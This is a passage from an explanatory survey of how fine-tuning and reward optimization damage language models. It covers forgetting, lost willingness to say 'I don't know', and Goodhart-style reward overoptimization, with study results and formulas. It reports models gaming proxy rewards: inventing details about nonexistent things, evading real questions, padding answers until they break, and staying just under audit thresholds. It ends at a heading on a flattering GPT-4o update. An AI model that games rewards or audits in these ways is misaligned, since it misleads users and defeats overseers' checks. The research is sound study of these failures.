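$$\text{push on Milan}\;\propto\;\eta\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

The push gets stronger as the two vectors overlap more. Results with partly scrambled names were consistent with this account. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the names became more like those of real places.

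This is good evidence for interference between similar facts, but it doesn't obviously explain why learning locations would harm answers about who founded a company. One possibility, from earlier work reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

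Fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from people or other models, whereas RL trains it on its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a robot-control model and on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. The RL runs rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and performance on older ones.

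RL barely changed the language model's scores on six older benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small improvement on the task came with large drops in the older scores.

An invented example shows why this might happen. A question has two right answers, A and B, and the model usually gives a wrong one, C. RL can only strengthen right answers the model already produces, so it roughly preserves the proportions of A and B. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward whichever answer the dataset contains.

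| Answer | Starting model | After RL | After fine-tuning on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| B (right) | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| C (wrong) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the start | – | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the fine-tuned one has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward finds the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that are always right.

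They also found that KL divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In language models, it accounted for 71%. (They averaged over the original model's answers, which is the reverse of the direction used in the table.) When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than with RL, so the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

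Two later papers complicate this account. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that RL preserved more old ability than fine-tuning despite a larger KL divergence. However, they ran RL on a model that they had already fine-tuned, and they measured the divergence on old tasks instead of the new one, so their result doesn't test this account directly.

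*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) revisited an experiment in which fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had caused heavy forgetting and RL had not. With a different learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update), fine-tuning matched RL on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere.

Poor settings probably explain part of the reported gap, but perhaps not all of it, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many settings, and Joshi and colleagues' three main tasks did not include mathematics. RL looks safer when nobody checks old abilities, but careful fine-tuning can sometimes do as well.

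### Reinforcement learning can discourage "I don't know"

RL can still make a model less willing to decline a question. Under a typical verifiable reward, "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. Unlike ordinary forgetting, this change is directly favored by the training objective.

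*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that four models all declined unanswerable questions less often after RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, although the prompts invited them to reply "I don't know". The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before RL and 8% after it.

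The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining those. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

| Test | Standard RL | RL with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions declined | 9% | 99% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (harder problems) | 72% | 72% |
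| Accuracy on AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model barely changed at 10% and needed 30%. All the accuracy tests were in math, so they cannot show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of questions, including ones with false premises or missing context. Two models trained for reasoning declined to answer 24% less often on average than comparable models without that training. Both learned by imitating worked solutions, so this result does not isolate the effect of RL. The paper also compared Tülu 3 checkpoints from successive stages of training, and the RLVR stage did reduce appropriate refusals.

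A model may still be able to recognize unanswerable questions after further fine-tuning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to express this in their answers.

### Separating bad data from more training

When a model gets worse after training on poor data, the cause may be the quality of the data or the training itself. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by training models on equal amounts of "junk" and "control" posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. In one, junk posts were short and popular, while control posts were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. In the other, a language model sorted posts by the quality of their content.

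They continued next-token training on about 1.2 million tokens of posts for the popularity comparison, then gave every model, including the original, the same brief instruction training. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Definition of junk | Test | Original | Control posts | Junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
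| Short and popular | Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Short and popular | Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Low-quality content | Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Low-quality content | Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Low-quality content | Risk on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

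The step from "original" to "control" shows the effect of further training on posts, and the step from "control" to "junk" shows the extra effect of bad data. Most of the loss on science questions came from the junk, which accounted for 15 of the 20 points lost when it consisted of short and popular posts. But when the researchers sorted posts by quality, nearly all the added safety risk appeared with the control posts too. Narrow fine-tuning can change behavior broadly. Xing and colleagues note that earlier work found that even training on harmless tasks can undo a model's safety training.

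The control group doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training, because even good posts differ from the text the model saw before. Short posts might also have taught the model to answer briefly. After training on short, popular posts, it gave an answer with no reasoning in 84% of its failures on the science questions. But length isn't the whole explanation, since training on junk chosen by popularity alone still lowered its score on those questions by 16.6 points.

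Later clean training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged models on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The gap between the best repaired models and the original was still 17.3 points on science questions (down from 20), 9 on long texts (down from 23) and 17.4 on harmful requests (down from 27). They used general-purpose data, so training aimed at the lost skills might recover more.

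Accurate data can also do harm. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, learning true facts displaced other facts. Epoch or token counts are therefore a poor guide to damage without a control run on different data.

### What the remedies cost

**Smaller updates** often preserve much more performance on older tasks than they lose on the new one. When Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by the new-task score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered performance on other tasks by 7.1.

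On legal questions, the best fine-tuning setting gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 on older tasks. Limiting that loss to 2 points cut the gain to 7.3. Training loss and the distance the weights moved did not usefully predict this decline, so the researchers had to test old abilities directly.

A developer can also restrict which weights change. Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on old facts, but learned only 1% of the new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to change a model's style without updating its knowledge.

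Training for fewer epochs helps when the damage comes from slowly learned facts, as in the 2024 experiment, but training then ends before the model has learned most of them. Stopping early does little to prevent damage from a learning rate that is too high, because Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting began early in training.

**Mixing in old data**, or replay, restores some of the training objective's missing protection for old abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls it the most effective remedy but notes that the original data is rarely available. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that text generated by the model itself worked as well as real pretraining data, though limited model capacity still made some forgetting unavoidable. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining both kinds of replay to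 adapt the open model Nemotron 3 Super.

Replay need not slow new learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replaying some generic text during fine-tuning improved results on the new task, making the target data 1.87 times as efficient for instructions, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. The bigger drawback may be the work of choosing the mixture, since *Finetune Once* (2025) points out that the best ratio varies by subject and takes repeated experiments to find.

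Self-distillation penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities relative to an earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't need the old data. In the experiment with 8,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used it to reduce the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. On Alpaca, a more realistic set of instructions, factual accuracy fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 without it, and instruction following did not suffer. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, probably because a small change in the weights can still change the answers a lot.

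## Why does optimizing a reward eventually lower the quality it stands for?

Fine-tuning tends to damage abilities that the new data leaves out, but optimizing a reward can also damage the quality that the developer set out to improve. The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes, often a reward model's score. The gold reward is the better measure that the proxy stands for, such as the judgment of the people who will use the model. Overoptimization begins when further gains in the proxy reward lower the gold reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

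### Selecting for quality and for errors

A proxy score combines an answer's quality with the reward model's error. Answers with high scores therefore tend to be both better than average and overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With everything measured from its average, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of

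$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. The score overstates the improvement, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. Error of this kind therefore explains why quality rises less than the score, but not why it would fall.

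For quality to drop, errors must dominate among the highest scores. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 triggers a flaw in the reward model and scores 8, although its quality is −1. For all other answers, quality and error are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer draws several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing a flawed one | Average score | Average quality |
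|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4.9 | **2.0** |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 8.0 | −1.0 |

Up to 1,000 draws, flawed answers are rare enough that drawing more still helps. With 10,000 draws, a flawed answer turns up most of the time and, when it does, almost always gets the highest score. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady progress.

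Gao and colleagues think that a similar effect causes most of the decline with real reward models. A reward model learns from comparisons of ordinary answers and has to extrapolate to unusual ones. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

### An experiment with a model in place of people

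Measuring the decline precisely with human judges would take very many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

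They used RL, in most runs without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, but it changes which answers users see, so the distribution of those answers still has a KL divergence from the original model's.

To calculate it, rank all the model's possible answers by score, from *u* = 0 for the worst to *u* = 1 for the best. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank *u* more probable by a factor of *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, for which log *u* averages −1/*n*:

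$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is exact if no answers tie, and otherwise gives an upper bound.

### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues took *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

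In both, *a* determines how much quality rises at first, and *b* determines how strongly the errors then reduce it. The values of *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a gain of *a*²/(4*b*). For RL, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), with a gain of *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1). With further optimization, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for RL.

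Take best-of-n with illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | **1.00** |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Drawing 22,000 answers to each question works about as well here as drawing six. Quality declines slowly because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers drawn.

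The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. The RL formula is less natural, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because RL needed far more of it both to improve the model and to overoptimize it. The two methods' curves of gold reward against proxy reward were much more alike, though RL reached a higher peak.

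### What moved the peak

Larger reward models helped most predictably. As the reward model grew, the coefficient *b* fell smoothly and, for RL, *a* hardly changed. Even a small drop in *b* has a large effect in the RL law. With *a* = 1, lowering *b* from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from *d* = 20 to *d* = 55 and more than doubles the gain at the peak.

More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the results, but making four passes over the same ones did not.

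A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better. Quality peaked at almost the same KL for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the proxy score overestimated quality by almost the same amount in both. But the comparison covers only these two sizes.

A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the run settle closer to that model, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

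Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. If *k* successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, and *a* and *b* stay the same, the RL law becomes

$$R=k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Bigl(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Bigr)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

At a fixed distance, going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

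### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one than it was under the starting model. The language model in effect becomes its own reward model, scoring an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the starting model.

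Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. With all three methods, loosening the constraint first improved the summaries and then made them worse. With loose constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then declined.

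The RL law fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the RL law, so the results support an inverted U more than they support either formula.

The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Model size mattered more than in the earlier experiment, possibly because the language model also served as the reward model here, so both grew together.

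Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little of the model's behavior the comparisons determine. Suppose the data contains two judgments, and answer A is preferred to B in one and B to A in the other. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% minimizes the DPO loss. But the loss is just as low for a model that makes A and B equally improbable and almost always gives answer C, which nobody has judged.

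### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the largest divergence allowed, then

$$\text{achievable gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The intuition comes from picking the best of many random answers. If their quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above. For large *n*, the advantage grows as √(2 log *n*).

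A KL budget of *K* lets a developer pick roughly the best of e^*K* answers, which gives a gain of about √(2*K*). But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and carry no information about any others, so the developer can do no better than the best of those 2*M*. The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of e^*K* and 2*M*. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper bound of this form and showed that well-chosen comparisons can come within a constant factor of it.

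The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can rise by the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n, that increase allows about ten times as many samples. It allows much less extra training in RL, where KL without a penalty grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. If the old budget was 10, the new budget of 12.3 would allow only about 11% more steps.

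To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. These are the fits for the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, where an R² of 1 would be perfect:

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
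|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

The results clearly favor logarithmic growth, but the case for the square root is weaker. With noisy labels, plain log *M* fitted this proxy slightly better. With noise-free labels, the square-root version fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. These fits describe the height of the peak, so the advice on where to set the budget comes mainly from the theory. The study used no human judges and did not train a language model against the proxies.

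The theory explains why the gain reaches a ceiling, but not why quality then falls. To show that the ceiling is reachable, the proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each answer by its expected quality given all the comparisons. Optimizing that score harder would never lower expected quality, so the fall must come from the ways real reward models differ from this ideal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a related setting, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing a proxy unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true goal. Limited optimization can still help, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law.

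A developer can also choose more carefully which answers to label. Earlier methods focus on comparisons where the reward model's predictions are uncertain. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead chooses comparisons from the range of models that KL-penalized training could produce.

### Errors that a KL penalty doesn't stop

During training, a KL penalty reduces the reward when the model favors answers that the original model almost never gives. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

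Suppose the reward model overrates a certain answer by *t* points, and training raises that answer's probability to 1/*t*. The average reward then goes up by about one point, whatever the value of *t*. The KL cost depends on how rare the answer was before training:

| Overrated by (*t*) | Probability after training | KL cost if it started at 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it started at e^−*t* (light tail) |
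|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 points | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 points | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed to gain an extra point of reward shrinks toward zero as the error gets larger. A model could earn that point by giving an absurd answer once in a thousand times and otherwise behaving as before. The same method works for any number of points, so the proxy reward can grow without limit with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty raises quality instead.

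Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. They could not search every sequence, so rarer and larger errors may exist.

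If the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on an answer's quality. In one of their examples, a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet the highest scores go mostly to overrated middling answers.

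A different penalty can help with heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so gives a much larger penalty for making a rare answer common. In the heavy-tailed column above, the order-2 Rényi penalties would be 2.4, 4.6 and 6.9, rising with the size of the error instead of vanishing. The paper proves that capping this divergence limits how far the proxy reward can inflate. In its experiments, which included artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi divergence also kept the proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did.

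Capping the reward also removes the heavy tail, but it can create a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap made that loss count the same as a moderate one.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models score one answer 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another answer 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.2, but only because one model overrates it. Judging each answer by its lowest score favors the second, as does subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

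In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. They used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Best-of-n showed no overoptimization under either rule with up to 12,500 draws. Simple averaging still failed to prevent it when the labels were noisy.

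Overoptimization was harder to prevent in RL. Both rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final quality.

These results look less reassuring with human preference data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining with ensembles whose members had each gone through a separate pretraining run. On Reddit summaries, they measured how often a best-of-n answer beat one from the starting model:

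| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Even pretraining the five members separately did not remove the errors they all shared. After RL for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

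Each member of an ensemble also takes memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that use less of both, either by sharing most weights among the members or by averaging several models into one. These designs may have a drawback, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that members that share pretraining tend to make the same mistakes.

### Pessimistic selection

A developer can also be cautious with only one reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the shortfall of best-of-n from a good target model is at most about

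$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here *C* measures how rarely the original model gives the kind of answers that the target gives, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. More draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them, which shrinks the first term. They also give badly overrated answers more chances to appear, which increases the second. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is lowest near *n* = 160, at about 0.19, and returns to about 1 at *n* = 10,000. This is a worst case, and the decline that Gao and colleagues observed was much slower.

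One alternative to best-of-n also draws many answers but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. It discards answers that score below a threshold and picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to how far they exceed it. A very high score therefore makes an answer more likely to be picked, whereas best-of-n always picks the answer with the highest score. For a fixed degree of caution, the method's guaranteed quality does not fall as the number of draws grows. On GSM8K's school math problems, accuracy eventually fell as best-of-n drew more answers but held steady with this method.

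The developer still has to choose how cautious to be, and the best choice depends on how large the reward model's errors are, which is unknown. Too much caution rules out good answers, while too little provides only a weak guarantee.

### When the gold standard is also a model

Most of these experiments measure quality with another model, which also makes errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want.

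*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports this decline in training on human preferences, where win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued. The fall did not appear in simulation when GPT-4 was the only judge, but it did when the researchers used a varied set of simulated judges and added random errors to their labels. A gold model with perfectly consistent labels may therefore make optimization look safer than it is.

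Training the proxy and the gold model on the same data can also hide a decline. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same models with a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and with a general-purpose language model that was not trained on them. The language model's scores showed more overoptimization after RL. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate long answers, for example, the gold score will keep rising as answers get longer, and the measured peak will come too late.

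## What has overoptimization looked like in actual training?

The overoptimization laws come from experiments designed to trace a curve, with a gold score for every answer. Declines in other training runs have been less regular. Four cases are documented well enough to show what the reward was, what the model learned from it and how people noticed the problem.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

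Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used RL to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes/no legal questions. Their reward took no account of whether an answer was right. It counted the citations *c*, legal terms *l* and words *w* in each answer:

$$r=1.0\,\tilde{c}+0.7\,\tilde{l}+0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

Each tilde marks a count measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, with a cap of 3 in either direction. The researchers also logged correctness throughout the run, but never used it in training. These are the results at three early checkpoints:

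| Step (of 476) | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.35 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.34 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.09 | 0.33 |

These accuracies correspond to 42, 37 and 28 right answers, so chance could explain the drop from any one checkpoint to the next. But on a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7% after it. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. By McNemar's test, which compares paired results, a split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

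Accuracy fell 17 points between steps 15 and 45, but the measured KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence did not rule out overoptimization. This may be partly because RL software often reports KL per token. At 0.0073 per token, a 150-token answer would diverge by about 1.1 in total, roughly as much as keeping the best of seven answers. A yes/no answer also depends on very few tokens, so a model can get much worse at it while changing little else.

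Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, but the researchers had limited responses to 256 tokens, which is shorter. Responses grew until the limit cut off their last line.

Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this. Of the roughly 35 responses that still contained an answer, 66% were right, compared with 56% before training, but 35 responses are too few to show that the model kept its legal ability. They also trained only one model, once, and its accuracy before training was no better than a coin flip. The run is therefore only weak evidence that a bad reward damages legal reasoning,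 though it is good evidence that one can quickly make a model useless.

The log of correct answers revealed the problem, but two other checks missed it. The first, a score for how lawyerly a response looked, was meant as a warning sign, but it depended almost entirely on length, so it rose with the reward and stayed near its maximum. The second checked whether citations had a plausible form. Every case name it found in the trained model's responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long," which appeared five times.

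A small bonus for correctness would not have been enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under this reward, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. The bonus would have had to exceed roughly 2 points for a short, correct answer to match that average. Asking for the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit would be easier fixes.

### Reward models that favor invention or evasion

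Few developers would use such a crude reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a more typical setup, with learned reward models and a KL penalty. They trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, against proxy reward models built on the same two base models. They used the average score of two larger reward models as the gold reward.

Borrowing a term from economics, they call proxy reward without gold reward behind it "rent". With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the share of the proxy gain that is rent is

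$$1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward doesn't match is 40%. A share above 100% would mean that quality had fallen. After 600 steps, the share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pairing of language model and reward model. In one run, it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

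The gold reward leveled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. But they separately tested ordinary factual questions and requests for details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies, and found large changes on both that the average didn't show.

| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
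|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before RL) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before RL) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Factual accuracy dropped in all four pairings, even though the gold reward was higher than before training. Models trained against the Qwen reward model answered nearly every question and made up answers when they lacked the facts. Those trained against the Llama reward model usually explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. They made up less, but they also stopped answering questions about real things, so they had not learned to distinguish real things from made-up ones.

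These habits match what the reward models scored highly. On answers the models wrote before RL, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest admissions of uncertainty. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Neither reward model scored answers much higher for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and that habit did not increase. A developer can check a reward model for such biases before training by having it score pairs of answers that differ in one respect.

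Better reward models also help. When Wang and colleagues kept the best of 64 answers instead of using RL, the unbacked share fell from 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% with those trained on 80,000.

### Frequent audits with small fines

The same study tested random audits on the Qwen model trained against the Qwen reward model. An audited answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The researchers varied how often they audited and adjusted the fine so that the two multiplied to 1:

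| Answers audited | Size of fine | Win rate against the model before RL | Proxy gain without gold backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

The win rates come from judgments by two other language models, because the gold reward was used in training and was no longer an independent measure. Using the gold reward for every answer gave a win rate of 75.7%, so auditing a fifth of the answers produced about half of the possible improvement.

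Rare audits with heavy fines halved the unbacked share but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few very large fines dominated the updates and made training erratic. They also found weak evidence that models adapt to an audit with a fixed threshold by staying just below it.

Two common remedies did worse than using no audits. A penalty on length lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and taking the lower score from two different reward models lowered it to 61.4%. Coste and colleagues had found that a similar worst-case rule helped with five reward models, so the rule needs testing in each new setting. All the audited models had under 2 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the same audit rates would work for a much larger one.

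### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

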